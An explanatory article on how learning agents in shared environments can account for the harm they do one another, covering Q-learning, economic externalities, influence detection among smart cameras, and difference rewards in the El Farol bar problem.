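# How learning systems in a shared environment learn from the harm they do one another

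## What one learner's choices cost another, and why its own reward does not show it

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment. These programs, called agents, may control traffic lights, radio transmitters, cameras or characters in a game. Each agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (its reward) and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Because they share an environment, one agent's action can raise or lower another's reward. The agent whose decision has this side effect is the acting agent, and any agent whose results change because of it is an affected agent. Economists call such side effects externalities and have studied them for about a century, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

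### One learner and its table

At each step an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward along with a view of the new state. Its policy is the rule that leads from states to actions, and learning means changing the policy in the light of the rewards. A widely used method for this is Q-learning, which Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner (2019), in *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning*, take as their starting point. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The entry estimates how much reward the agent will collect in the long run if it takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. After each step the agent corrects the entry for the action it has just taken:

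Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry for any action a′ in that state. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward. The bracket holds the error, which is the new estimate of the action's value minus the current entry. The learning rate α, above 0 and at most 1, sets the fraction of that error the agent corrects in one update. Suppose the current entry is 20, the reward is 8, the largest entry in the next state is 15, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 8 + 0.9 × 15 = 21.5. The error is therefore 1.5, and the agent raises the entry by a tenth of that, to 20.15.

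A bandit is a simpler problem without states. The learner repeatedly chooses among fixed options ("arms") whose average payoffs it does not know, and tries to find the best one.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes how, when a second learner joins the environment, the next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, the combination of what all the agents do at that step. The agents usually choose at the same moment, so none of them can see the others' choices first. But an agent that runs the rule above still keeps a table of only its own actions and updates it using only its own r. If an action reduces the neighbour's reward by 4 units, r and the correction to the table are the same as if the action had not affected the neighbour's reward. More experience does not help, because it only improves the agent's estimate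 of what the action earns for the agent itself.

### Two firms on one river

How much such blindness costs is easiest to see in an example that Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, use throughout their paper. Firm 1 sits upstream and firm 2 downstream. Both sell their product at a fixed price, both have costs that rise ever faster with output, and each unit that firm 1 makes does a constant amount of damage to firm 2, for instance because pollutants in the water cut firm 2's production. The paper leaves the quantities as letters. The following numbers are invented for illustration: the price is 10, making q units costs q²/2, and each unit from firm 1 costs firm 2 an amount of 4. The profits are then

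firm 1: 10q₁ − q₁²/2

firm 2: 10q₂ − q₂²/2 − 4q₁

Firm 1 gains from expanding as long as one more unit costs less to make than it sells for, which holds up to 10 units. Firm 2 also makes 10 units, whatever firm 1 does, because the damage it suffers does not depend on its own output. Social welfare is the sum of all agents' utilities, which here is the two firms' combined profit.

| Units firm 1 makes | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Social welfare |
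|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 42 | 26 | 68 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 60 |

Left to itself, firm 1 chooses 10 units, and total welfare is 60. Total welfare is highest at 6 units, where it is 68. Each one-unit reduction saves firm 2 the full 4. The reduction from 10 units to 9 costs firm 1 only 0.5, and the next three cost it 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so all four raise total welfare. Going from 6 to 5 would cost firm 1 more than firm 2 would save, 4.5 against 4, so total welfare would fall.

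The damage in this example is an externality, an effect of one agent's action on another's utility that the acting agent neither pays for nor is paid for. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) restate the definition for learning agents in *LOPT*, as an effect on others that does not show up in the agent's own local reward. Externalities can be good or bad, and Pigou mentions both kinds in *The Economics of Welfare*. Lamps at the doors of private houses also light the street, while rabbits from game reserves overrun the neighbour's land. An agent will do too little of what has good effects on others and too much of what has bad ones.

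Some losses to a neighbour are not harms of this kind. When a better machine lowers the price of a product, the owners of old machines lose income, but Pigou argues that buyers gain at least as much from the lower price. He thinks it would be a mistake for the innovator to hold back for the old producers' sake. An agent that learned only about the losses would wrongly conclude that the new machine did harm overall.

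If firm 1 were a learning program that tried different outputs and kept the most profitable one, it would settle on 10 units, and a better program would get there sooner. Each later round would then produce 8 units less welfare than the best choice. Scheid and colleagues prove for a general two-player bandit that, without payments between the players, the total loss grows in proportion to time.

Economics has two classic remedies for the gap between private and social returns. Pigou proposed that the state close it with "bounties and taxes", subsidizing activities that help outsiders and taxing those that harm them. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued in response that the parties can close the gap themselves by bargaining, and that if bargaining costs nothing, they will arrive at the same level of activity whichever of them the law favors.

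Both remedies work in the example. With a tax of 4 per unit, firm 1 keeps 6 from each sale, so it expands to 6 units, where the next unit would cost 6 to make. It pays 24 in tax and keeps a profit of 18. The tax only transfers money, so the total is still 68. It leads firm 1 to the same decision as subtracting firm 2's loss from its own profit with a weight of one, though the right weight is harder to determine when the size of the loss is uncertain.

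Under bargaining, firm 2 could offer to pay firm 1 to cut from 10 units to 6. The cut would lower firm 1's profit by 8 and be worth 16 to firm 2, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off. If the law instead let firm 2 forbid all pollution, firm 1 would have to buy permission to pollute. It would buy permission for only 6 units, because a seventh would add 3.5 to its profit but do damage of 4.

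Coase also objected to economists asking how to restrain A from harming B, because restraining A harms A, and the two harms have to be compared. In the top row of the table, a complete ban on firm 1's production spares firm 2 all damage but yields a total of 50, which is 10 less than with no interference. Similarly, a learning agent that avoids every action with a bad side effect can do more damage than one that ignores side effects.

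Neither remedy provides a way to find the number 4. Whoever sets the tax has to know it, and the bargainers have to know what a cut in output is worth to each of them. Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption", and he listed the work it leaves out: finding out whom to deal with, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and checking that the other side keeps it. A learning program in firm 1's place would know even less at the start, because it would not know its own profit from 6 units, let alone firm 2's.

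### When both agents keep adjusting

The river runs one way. Firm 1's profit does not depend on anything firm 2 does, so firm 1 at least has a fixed problem to learn. Most shared environments are less tidy, and two agents typically get in each other's way. Let each of two agents choose a level of activity q and earn

10q − q²/2 − 0.5 · q · (neighbour's q)

These numbers are also invented, but the form is standard, and *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) uses it as its first example. The factor 0.5 is the coupling, which is how strongly one agent's activity reduces the other's earnings. An agent's best reply, the level that earns it the most given its neighbour's current level, is 10 − 0.5 · (neighbour's q), or zero if that number is negative.

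Suppose each agent has learned alone, where the best level was 10 and earned 50. When they are put together, both play 10 and each earns nothing. Each then switches to 5, the best reply to a neighbour at 10. Each now earns 25, the most it can earn if the pair share equally. But the best reply to a neighbour at 5 is 7.5, with an expected reward of about 28. Both agents make that move at once, so each gets 18.75 instead. Their next replies are 6.25 and then 6.875, and the sequence settles at 6.67, where each agent earns 22.2.

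Each agent is learning about a situation that its neighbour's learning keeps changing. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but it stops being the best reply once the opponent begins to learn. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), an agent's expected return can change even though its own policy and the rules of the environment stay the same, and the convergence guarantees for single learners then no longer hold. The environment can also change independently of the agents' learning, and *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts both as sources of non-stationarity. An agent cannot tell from a drop in its own reward which of the two caused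 it.

In a Q-table, this problem shows up as outdated entries. The value 50 for "play 10" was correct when the agent was alone. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the common advice for a single learner, which is to shrink the learning rate α over time so that the estimates settle. But if a neighbour is still learning, a small α keeps the outdated 50 in the table for a long time. A large α lets the agent keep up with its neighbour but also makes it react to every chance fluctuation.

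Whether the replies settle depends on the coupling. In the example, the resting point is 6.67. The agents start 3.33 above it, then land 1.67 below it, then 0.83 above it. Each round halves the distance, because the coupling is 0.5, and switches the side, because an agent whose neighbour does one unit too much responds by doing half a unit too little. With a coupling of exactly 1, the distance stays the same and both agents keep swinging between 10 and 0. With a coupling above 1, the distance grows. At 1.5, for example, the resting point is 4, and if both agents start at 4.4, they move to 3.4, 4.9, 2.65 and 6.03, and the swings widen until both are jumping between 10 and 0 together. Parise and Ozdaglar show that simultaneous best replies are guaranteed to converge if the reply rule is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two starting points closer together.

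The timing of moves matters here as much as the strength of the coupling. If the two agents with a coupling of 1.5 take turns instead of moving together, the swings stop with one agent playing 10 and the other playing 0, its best reply. Neither then has a reason to change. Parise and Ozdaglar point to a similar general result, that strong coupling in games like this produces an equilibrium in which some agents are inactive.

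The number of neighbours matters too. With five agents that all affect one another at a coupling of 0.5, each faces four neighbours, and simultaneous replies double the distance from equilibrium every round, although any two of the agents alone would have settled quickly. Replies settle more easily when effects run one way. Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2021), in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, prove convergence for networks in which influence only flows downwards, as among cities along a river. The city at the top depends on nobody and settles first, the next one then faces a fixed neighbour, and so on downstream. They also show that replies can cycle forever when the effects run in a loop, or when one party benefits from another's activity but harms it in return.

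The harm remains after learning has settled. At 6.67 each, the target has stopped moving and neither agent can improve its own reward, yet both earn 22.2 where they could earn 25. One more unit from either would reduce its neighbour's reward by 3.33, and only the neighbour takes that loss into account. The river example also shows that a stable target does not ensure a good joint result, since firm 1 never had a moving target and still chose the wrong output.

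The mutual example also shows that social welfare, the sum of the two rewards, does not measure how evenly the reward is divided. With a coupling of 0.5, the sum depends only on the agents' combined activity and reaches its maximum of 50 whenever that activity is 10. The agents can reach this maximum by splitting the activity equally, which gives each a reward of 25, or by having one agent do all of it, which gives that agent 50 and the other nothing.

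### Direct reward and indirect feedback

To take account of its neighbours, an agent therefore needs a second kind of information. Its direct reward is the payoff for its own task, such as firm 1's profit or the r in the Q-learning rule. Indirect feedback is information about the agent's effect on others. Rudolph and colleagues use these terms differently. In their paper, direct feedback comes from a system's environment, and indirect feedback is a reward that somebody assigns by hand. A network router that measures its own throughput gets direct feedback in their sense, and one whose operator types in a score gets indirect feedback. Both signals concern the router's own success, so both are direct reward as defined here.

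Indirect feedback can reach the acting agent in several ways. The affected agent can report its loss, as firm 2 might tell firm 1 that each unit costs it 4. It can set a price for the harm and let the acting agent work out how much activity is worthwhile. It can offer to pay the acting agent for restraint, so that the acting agent gives up income by causing harm. An overseer that observes every agent can compute the effect and adjust the acting agent's reward, which is how Hua and colleagues bring Pigou's tax into machine learning. The consequences can also return through the environment without anyone sending a signal, as when an agent that takes too much from a common stock later finds less of it.

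If every agent received the sum of all rewards, its reward r would include the harm it does to others, but also everything else that affects the sum. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that collect resources for a common score. One sees a resource and walks away from it just as the other picks one up elsewhere, and the score rises by 1. The first agent also receives the 1, so it learns to walk away. The difficulty of telling which agent's action brought about a result is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as the group grows. To be useful, feedback has to reflect the individual agent's own effect.

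The last route, through the environment, can teach an agent the opposite of what it should, though it may seem the most natural route because it needs no messages and no overseer. In the mutual example with a coupling of 0.5, if one agent stops adjusting and holds its activity at 10, its neighbour, which keeps making best replies, retreats to 5. The first agent now earns 25, up from 22.2 at the resting point, while the neighbour's earnings fall from 22.2 to 12.5. The only feedback the first agent receives is a less crowded environment and a higher reward.

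## Smart cameras that find out which neighbours affect them

Before an agent can take account of its neighbours, it has to know which of them matter, and in a network of surveillance cameras this is often unclear. Rudolph and colleagues study smart cameras, which contain a small computer and can pan, tilt and zoom. Suppose the cameras have to build 3D models of passing objects. This takes views from at least two angles, so a camera's success depends on where other cameras point, but only if they can see the same ground. An engineer could list the relevant pairs by hand, but owners add and move cameras, parts fail, and neighbouring devices may belong to somebody else. Rudolph and colleagues therefore propose that each camera learn, while running, which other cameras' settings affect its reward. *Mutual Influences in Self-adaptive and Autonomously Learning Systems* (2020), Rudolph's doctoral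 dissertation, presents the same research at greater length and adds worked calculations and a method for effects that arrive late.

The method asks little of the neighbours. They may run a different algorithm, or never learn at all, as long as they disclose their settings. The camera that does the measuring is the affected agent, and it repeats five steps:

1. It records its own settings and the reward it received.
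2. It sends its settings to the other cameras and collects theirs.
3. For each setting of each neighbour, it estimates how strongly its own reward depends on that setting.
4. It compares the estimate with what a neighbour without any influence would have produced.
5. If a neighbour stands out, the camera changes its own learning to take that neighbour into account.

The fourth step is necessary because a limited sample almost always shows some dependence, even between unrelated things. The camera therefore invents a neighbour that has the same range of settings as the real one but picks them at random and affects nothing. If the real neighbour does not score clearly higher than the invented one, the camera has no grounds to take the real one into account. Rudolph and colleagues also consider a fixed threshold, but a suitable value may not be known for every application.

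### Measuring dependence

The third step needs a measure of dependence. One candidate is mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. For a reward X and a neighbour's setting Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the share of steps in which reward x and setting y occur together, and p(x) · p(y) is the share expected if the two were independent. The sum runs over all combinations of x and y. With a base-2 logarithm, the result is in bits, and one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. Mutual information is zero only if reward and setting are independent.

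Rudolph works through a case with two robots and a heavy box. Each robot pushes or pulls at random, and the box moves only if both push. Robot A earns 1 when the box moves and 0 otherwise, so it earns 1 in a quarter of all steps, always while B is pushing. If B's actions did not affect A's reward, "A earns 1 and B pushes" would occur in an eighth of the steps. It occurs twice as often, which contributes 0.25 × log₂ 2 = 0.25 to the sum. "A earns 0 and B pulls" is also more common than expected and adds 0.21, while "A earns 0 and B pushes" is rarer than expected and subtracts 0.15. The total is 0.31 bits.

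The more familiar correlation coefficients are quicker to compute than distance covariance but detect fewer kinds of dependence. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients compare ranks, so they also detect curves that only rise or only fall. The relationship between a neighbour's pan angle and a reward can easily have a different shape, since the reward may peak when the neighbour points at 90 degrees and fall on both sides. Distance covariance detects any kind of dependence but requires comparing every sample with every other.

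Mutual information also detects any kind of dependence, but the simple formula only works for settings that take a limited number of values. Continuous settings need an estimator based on the distances between nearby samples, or their values can be sorted into bins. The maximal information coefficient automates the choice of bins by using the division with the highest mutual information relative to the maximum possible for that number of bins. The number of bins has to be limited, because otherwise every sample could get its own bin and everything would look dependent. *Mutual Influences in Interwoven Systems and their detection* (Mumbuveetil Sasankan, 2018) gives the usual limit for N samples as N^0.6 cells in the grid, or about 63 for 1,000 samples.

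### When an agent's own setting hides the influence

All of these measures can fail on a case that looks simple. Mumbuveetil Sasankan describes two agents, A and B, with two settings each. B earns 1 if its setting matches A's and 0.5 if it does not:

| B's reward | A on setting 1 | A on setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B on setting 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B on setting 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

A affects B, but if both choose at random, the mutual information between A's setting and B's reward is 0. B's reward is 1 in half of the steps, whichever setting A is on. Each combination of B's reward and A's setting therefore occurs in a quarter of the steps, as it would if the two were unrelated. Every logarithm in the sum is then log₂ 1, which is 0, so the sum is also 0.

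In the steps where B was on setting 1, B earned 1 whenever A was on setting 1 and 0.5 whenever A was on setting 2. Each of these two combinations makes up half of those steps, but would make up a quarter if A's setting and B's earnings were independent. Each contributes 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The result is the same for B's other setting, so A's setting explains all the variation in B's earnings that B's own setting does not.

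This technique is called conditioning. It is harder with continuous settings, because no two steps have exactly the same pan angle. Rudolph and colleagues therefore cut each range in half and treat all values within a half as equal. A camera that examines its neighbour's pan has to hold five other settings roughly constant: the neighbour's tilt and zoom, and its own pan, tilt and zoom. Halving those five ranges gives 2⁵ = 32 groups of samples. The camera estimates the dependence within each group and adds up the results. A finer division would match the real influence more closely but leave fewer samples per group. With 3,000 samples, each group has about 94, and Rudolph considers about that many sufficient for the camera scenes.

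### Tests with robots and cameras

The first test used the box. In each of 100 runs, the experimenters checked whether robot B scored higher than a hypothetical robot. With 40 steps of data, every measure except the continuous version of mutual information ranked the two correctly in all 100 runs. That version works poorly with settings that take only two values. In most runs, 15 steps were enough to get the ranking right.

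The partner's influence was harder to detect with a two-man saw. One robot has to push while the other pulls, and which of them should push depends on the position of the saw. Both robots earn 1 if it moves. Without conditioning, the measures picked the real robot in only 30 to 50% of runs. The rate could fall below the 50% expected from guessing because the experimenters counted ties as failures. The measures did poorly because the left robot needs its partner to pull in one position and push in the other, so on average the partner's choice seems irrelevant. Rudolph calculated that the mutual information is 0 without conditioning, but 0.31 bits for each fixed choice of the left robot, as with the box. With conditioning, detection was almost perfect after 30 steps, though the continuous version of mutual information needed about 90.

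The camera tests ran in simulation. Cameras earned a reward of 1 for every object that at least two of them observed in the same step. Cameras 1 and 2 could see some of the same ground, while camera 3 stood apart. All three chose new settings at random in every step. In ten runs, the experimenters checked whether camera 1 rated camera 2 as more influential than camera 3.

In the first scene, all objects passed through the area between cameras 1 and 2. After a few hundred steps, most measures ranked the pan and tilt correctly in every run. Only the maximal information coefficient detected the zoom's influence fairly reliably, because zooming usually changes the size of the reward and seldom whether there is one. In the second scene, the cameras kept their positions, but objects came from the north and south and moved all around cameras 1 and 2. The unconditioned measures failed to detect the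 influence of camera 2's pan within 2,000 steps, and Pearson's coefficient also failed to detect that of its tilt. When objects are on all sides, the best direction for camera 2 depends on where camera 1 is pointing, much as in the table of matching settings. After the experimenters introduced the 32 groups, detection was flawless.

The perfect scores are unlikely to be luck, even with only ten runs, because guessing would get all ten right only once in 1,024 attempts. The tests are also easy because Camera 1 only had to tell one neighbour that mattered from one that did not, and both neighbours kept choosing at random.

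### Coincidence mistaken for influence

Random settings make a correlation between one camera's setting and another's reward evidence of influence. As in a randomised medical trial, if camera 2 chooses its pan angle at random, only a real effect or chance can link that angle to camera 1's reward. Cameras stop choosing at random once they have learned something, and this can create false links. Rudolph and colleagues describe two systems that each alternate between two settings. System A earns 0.5 on one and 0.8 on the other, whatever B does. If both switch at the same moment, B's setting predicts A's reward perfectly, so B looks highly influential. Conditioning on A's own setting would expose this coincidence, because A's reward doesn't vary while that setting stays the same. But a camera that conditions by splitting its setting ranges in half holds its settings only roughly constant, so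 some of the false link can remain. The link also weakens if one of the systems occasionally fails to switch.

Learning agents already make some random choices to discover better actions. A common rule, called ε-greedy, is to take a random action with probability ε and the best-known action otherwise. To find out how much randomness the detection needs, Rudolph and colleagues ran the second scene with cameras that used Q-learning. Each camera had 12 pan angles, 3 tilt angles and 2 zoom levels, for 72 states in total. The cameras began with ε at 1, so every action was random, and reduced it by a tenth every 10,000 steps until it reached 0.05. They estimated the influences from the latest 10,000 steps.

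Detection of the pan worked well for about the first 50,000 steps, while roughly two thirds or more of the actions were random. After that, some measures became less accurate, and the average detection rate was about 80%. Detection of the tilt stayed reliable for longer, while detection of the zoom became unreliable. The continuous version of mutual information, which was the slowest measure with the robots, still detected the pan perfectly at low ε, when few actions were random, so the best measure depends on the task.

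Less exploration also hides real influences. The mutual information between a setting and anything else is close to zero when the setting hardly changes, and exactly zero when it is constant. In the example of the two firms on the river, each unit from the upstream firm costs the downstream firm 4. Once the upstream firm has settled on 10 units, the downstream firm's records contain no round with a different output to compare, so the method would report no influence even though the downstream firm still loses 40 every round.

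If an application cannot tolerate so many random actions, Rudolph and colleagues advise discarding non-random steps until random actions make up enough of the sample. With ε at 0.05, 10,000 steps contain about 500 random actions. To hold the random share at two thirds, the camera can keep only 250 of the other steps, which leaves 750 samples, or about 23 for each of the 32 groups. Collecting 3,000 usable samples would take 40,000 steps, so a network that has mostly stopped exploring will be slow to detect a new neighbour.

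### Adding a neighbour to the state

When a camera finds an influential neighbour, it adds the neighbour's setting to its own state. Its Q-table then has a separate entry for each combination of its own state, its action and the neighbour's setting, so the camera can learn to point one way when the neighbour faces north and another when it faces south. Adding the neighbour's 12 pan angles increases the camera's states from 72 to 864, and adding its tilt and zoom too increases them to 5,184.

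Starting this larger table from nothing would waste what the camera already knows. If the neighbour's setting has k possible values, each old state s turns into k new states s′₁ to s′ₖ, and the camera copies the old value into all of them:

Q(s′ᵢ, a) := Q(s, a) for every i from 1 to k and every action a

Suppose the entry for turning left in some state is 20, and the camera adds its neighbour's two zoom levels to its description of that state. Both new entries start at 20. If the neighbour makes no difference in that state, both are already correct. If it does, further experience may move one to 24 and the other to 16. If the neighbour turns out to be irrelevant, the camera merges the states again by averaging their values. To make such errors rarer, the camera adds a neighbour's setting only if the neighbour's score exceeds the notional neighbour's by a set factor, and it adds only the highest-ranked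 setting after each round of estimates.

The larger state also eases the moving target problem. A camera whose table has an entry for each of the neighbour's settings can keep those entries when the neighbour learns something new, because the reward for a pair of settings does not depend on how often the neighbour chooses its setting. This holds fully only if the camera considers just the immediate reward. If it also considers later rewards, each entry includes an estimate of what the neighbour will do next.

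To use such a table, the camera needs its neighbour's setting before it chooses its own, so it waits. If two cameras waited for each other, neither would ever choose. Each time a camera adds a neighbour's setting to its state, the system must check that the chains of waiting cameras do not form a loop. As a result, when two cameras affect each other immediately, only one can adapt to the other's current choice. The order of the cameras resembles that of cities along a river, for which Bayer and colleagues proved that best replies converge.

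In Rudolph and colleagues' second three-camera scene, the reward reached its optimum of about 25 after 250,000 steps when camera 1 had camera 2's settings in its state from the beginning. Cameras that had to detect the influence first reached a similar level but took longer. Copying the old values did not help here, because the correct values differed in every state. Cameras that learned alone never reached that reward level.

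The last scene had six cameras and pillars that blocked some views, so only five of the fifteen possible pairs could watch the same ground. Averaged over ten runs, cameras that learned alone earned a reward of about 2. They stopped improving at around 250,000 steps, when exploration had become rare, because each kept to the single setting that had worked best for it so far. Cameras that detected their neighbours and added them to the state earned more than 3, with little difference between using 3,000 and 10,000 samples for the detection. In one run that the paper shows in detail, the links the cameras had formed after 200,000 steps matched the real pattern of influence.

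That is an improvement of about half over learning alone, but the paper does not compare the method with other ways of coordinating several learners. It also does not compare it, in the six-camera scene, with the cruder approach of giving every camera the settings of all five others. That approach would need 72⁶ states, about 139 billion, in each camera's table, which is why much of the benefit of detection comes from letting a camera leave out some of its neighbours.

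Finding out which neighbours matter also takes computation. With n cameras and k settings each, every camera has to examine every other one, which takes n(n−1)k estimates. That is 90 for six cameras with three settings and 29,700 for a hundred, roughly the size of the largest test networks that Rudolph mentions. The number falls once the cameras have found the first influences. On an ordinary desktop processor, 150,000 steps of the six-camera scene took about 1.9 hours, including the simulation and the learning. Larger networks could examine one neighbour at a time, or start with a measure that needs little computation and use a more demanding one only if the first finds nothing.

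### Who has to adjust

Some influences are delayed, which Rudolph illustrates with another river. A car factory runs on solar power when the sun shines and on a petroleum generator when it does not. Chemicals from the generator drift downstream to a fish farm, which has an electric filter but wants to run it as little as possible. The farm can compare its reward with what the factory was doing one step ago, two steps ago and so on, using a separate estimate for each delay. In a simulated smart factory, most measures detected one workbench's influence on another at the correct delay of five steps in all 100 runs. At the other delays from zero to nine steps, the real workbench scored above the notional one only about half the time, as expected by chance.

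Once the fish farm knows the delay, it can run the filter only while the water is polluted. The factory, the acting agent here, goes on as before. The farm pays for the electricity, and the factory's reward doesn't reflect this cost. If the factory could prevent the discharge more cheaply than the farm can filter it, neither would find out.

The camera experiments do not raise this problem, because two cameras that watch the same object both gain from it. Mumbuveetil Sasankan also describes a second possible reward, which divides the credit for a newly detected object equally among all the cameras that see it, so a second observer cuts the first one's reward from 1 to one half. The affected camera does not need to know in advance whether its neighbour helps or harms it. Once the detection method flags the neighbour, the camera will learn through its own Q-table to look at the same object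 under the first reward and elsewhere under the second. But Mumbuveetil Sasankan gives no figures for the second reward, and none of the learning experiments tests a neighbour that does harm.

Results would probably be worse in that case. In the earlier example of two agents that get in each other's way, an agent that held its activity at 10 gained because its neighbour kept retreating. An affected agent that detects the influence, waits for the other's choice and gives the best reply is in the same position as that neighbour. The acting agent, which learns from its own reward alone, learns to take advantage of this by settling at 10, where it earns the most, and the pair's total drops from 44.4 to 37.5.

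A neighbour could learn about the harm it causes if it received the affected agent's rewards. Rudolph and colleagues suggest sending rewards to the neighbour instead of settings, so that the neighbour calculates its own influence. They suggest this to reduce network traffic, since a reward usually takes less data than a set of settings, and only for systems that are trusted and willing to share their resources. They do not propose that the neighbour then change its behaviour.

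Even with access to the rewards, the acting agent would get little guidance from these measures. Suppose the upstream firm in the first river example switches at random between 0 and 10 units. Its neighbour's profit is then 50 or 10, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The mutual information would still be 1 bit if each unit did damage of only 0.04, making the profit 50 or 49.6, or even if each unit raised the neighbour's profit by 4. Pearson's coefficient would be −1 in the first two cases and +1 in the third, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Rudolph and colleagues recommend considering absolute values when comparing neighbours, which removes the direction too. In the first case, a straight line fitted to the same records would show the neighbour's profit falling by 4 for every unit, which the upstream firm would need to know to weigh the damage against its own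 gain.

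## The crowded bar: rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

The dependence measures in the camera experiments can show that one agent affects another, but not how large the effect is or whether it is harmful. A difference reward captures both by giving an agent the total result minus what the total would have been if the agent had been absent or had taken some fixed default action. An agent that adds nothing to the total gets zero, and an agent that reduces the others' results by more than it gains gets a negative reward.

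Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested this reward on a puzzle that W. B. Arthur had published in 1994. People decide separately whether to go to a bar, which is only pleasant if it isn't too crowded. If most of them expect a quiet evening, they all turn up and it is packed. In the 1999 version, each agent picks one of seven nights every week, and the total for the week is

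G = Σ αₖ · xₖ · e^(−xₖ/c)

Here xₖ is the number of guests on night k, αₖ is the importance of that night, and the sum runs over the seven nights. The constant c is the attendance at which a night is worth most, and Wolpert and colleagues set it to 6. If the guests share a night's value equally, each gets αₖ · e^(−xₖ/c). For a night with α = 1, the numbers are:

| Guests | Value of the night | Each guest's share | Difference reward of one guest |
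|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.820 | 0.607 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 2.207 | 0.368 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 2.180 | 0.311 | −0.03 |
| 12 | 1.624 | 0.135 | −0.13 |
| 24 | 0.440 | 0.018 | −0.06 |

The seventh guest enjoys 0.31, so she has a reason to come. But her arrival lowers the share of each of the other six from 0.368 to 0.311, a total loss of 0.34, and the value of the night drops from 2.207 to 2.180. Her difference reward counts the others' loss with a weight of one, so it is the 0.31 she gains minus the 0.34 they lose, or about −0.03.

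The same calculation works for the two firms on the river. Total welfare was 50 without firm 1's output, so firm 1's difference reward is 60 − 50 = 10 if it makes 10 units and 68 − 50 = 18 if it makes 6. A firm that learned from this reward would choose 6 units. The 18 is also what firm 1 kept after paying the tax of 4 per unit.

### Why raising the difference reward raises the total

Wolpert and colleagues call their version the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never existed. For agent i, which takes action aᵢ while the others take the actions a₋ᵢ, it is

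Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(default, a₋ᵢ)

In the bar, the default is to attend on no night. The second term does not contain aᵢ, so when the agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, only the first term changes, and Dᵢ and G rise or fall by the same amount. Suppose a guest leaves a night with seven people and joins one that had three. Her difference reward goes from −0.03 to 0.23, a gain of 0.26. The night she left gains 0.03 and the night she joined gains 0.23, so G also rises by 0.26.

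Wolpert and colleagues call a system with this property factored. In a factored system, if no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own action, no agent can raise the total that way either, though several agents changing together might. Giving each guest an equal share of the night's reward does not make the system factored, even though the shares add up to the total, because the seventh guest raises her own reward by coming but lowers the total.

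According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, every reward of this form is factored, whatever the default. Instead of a fixed default, the reward can use the agent's own average behaviour. The agent receives the total minus the average total it would have produced by redrawing its action from its current policy. This reward, called the aristocrat utility, usually gives a clearer signal but takes more work to compute.

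Difference rewards do not divide the total among the agents, unlike a joint penalty split by blame. Six guests who create a value of 2.207 receive difference rewards of about 0.03 each, or 0.21 together. The reward can also be zero for useful work. If two firefighters soak the same patch of ground, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. In tasks that succeed only when several agents act together, an agent that makes the right move alone also earns nothing. One remedy, a 2016 method called D++, adds imaginary copies of the agent and checks whether they would raise the total.

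### Picking out one agent's effect

A simpler way to make a system factored is to give every agent the total as its reward, but that brings back the credit assignment problem. If six extra guests turn up on some other night that already had six, that night's value falls by 0.58. This drop would add noise to our seventh guest's reward about twenty times as large as her own effect.

Learnability measures this problem as how much an agent's reward changes when the agent changes its own action, divided by how much it changes when the others change theirs. With the total as the reward, every other guest's choice affects the denominator. With the difference reward, the six nights the guest did not attend have the same value in both terms, so they cancel. Other people still affect her reward through the attendance on her own night, but most of the noise is gone. For the bar, Wolpert and colleagues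 put the learnability of the difference reward at about 11 times that of the total. The difference reward also requires less communication, because a guest only needs to know how many people came on her night.

A reward that depended only on the agent's own action would have no noise, but a guest could not learn from it whether her night was full. Wolpert and Tumer show in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* that perfect learnability and factoredness are in general incompatible.

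### Selfish, team and difference rewards in the same bar

The experiment used 168 agents, four times as many as the seven nights could hold at six agents each. Each agent treated the nights much like the arms of a bandit and explored less as time went on. Wolpert and colleagues ran the experiment 50 times with each of three rewards and averaged the results. The rewards were a selfish reward (the agent's share of the night), a team reward (the total for the week) and the difference reward.

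In one version, only one night had any value. Agents with the team reward took 1,250 weeks to reach the best possible total, and those with the difference reward got there about five times as fast. When all seven nights counted equally, the team reward took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. The selfish agents did badly in both versions and got worse with time. Wolpert and colleagues also varied the number of agents in the single-night version. The team reward worked well in small groups but worse as the group grew, while the difference reward was hardly affected.

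In week 2,000 of a typical run with seven equal nights, the selfish agents had spread out evenly, at roughly 24 a night, for an average total of 3.25. The team-reward agents were still learning and had reached 6.01. The agents with difference rewards scored 13.05, with six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 all on the seventh. A selfish agent among those 132 would have moved to a less crowded night, where it would have received 0.31 instead of almost nothing. But moving would have lowered its difference reward from roughly zero to −0.03, so the agents with difference rewards stayed.

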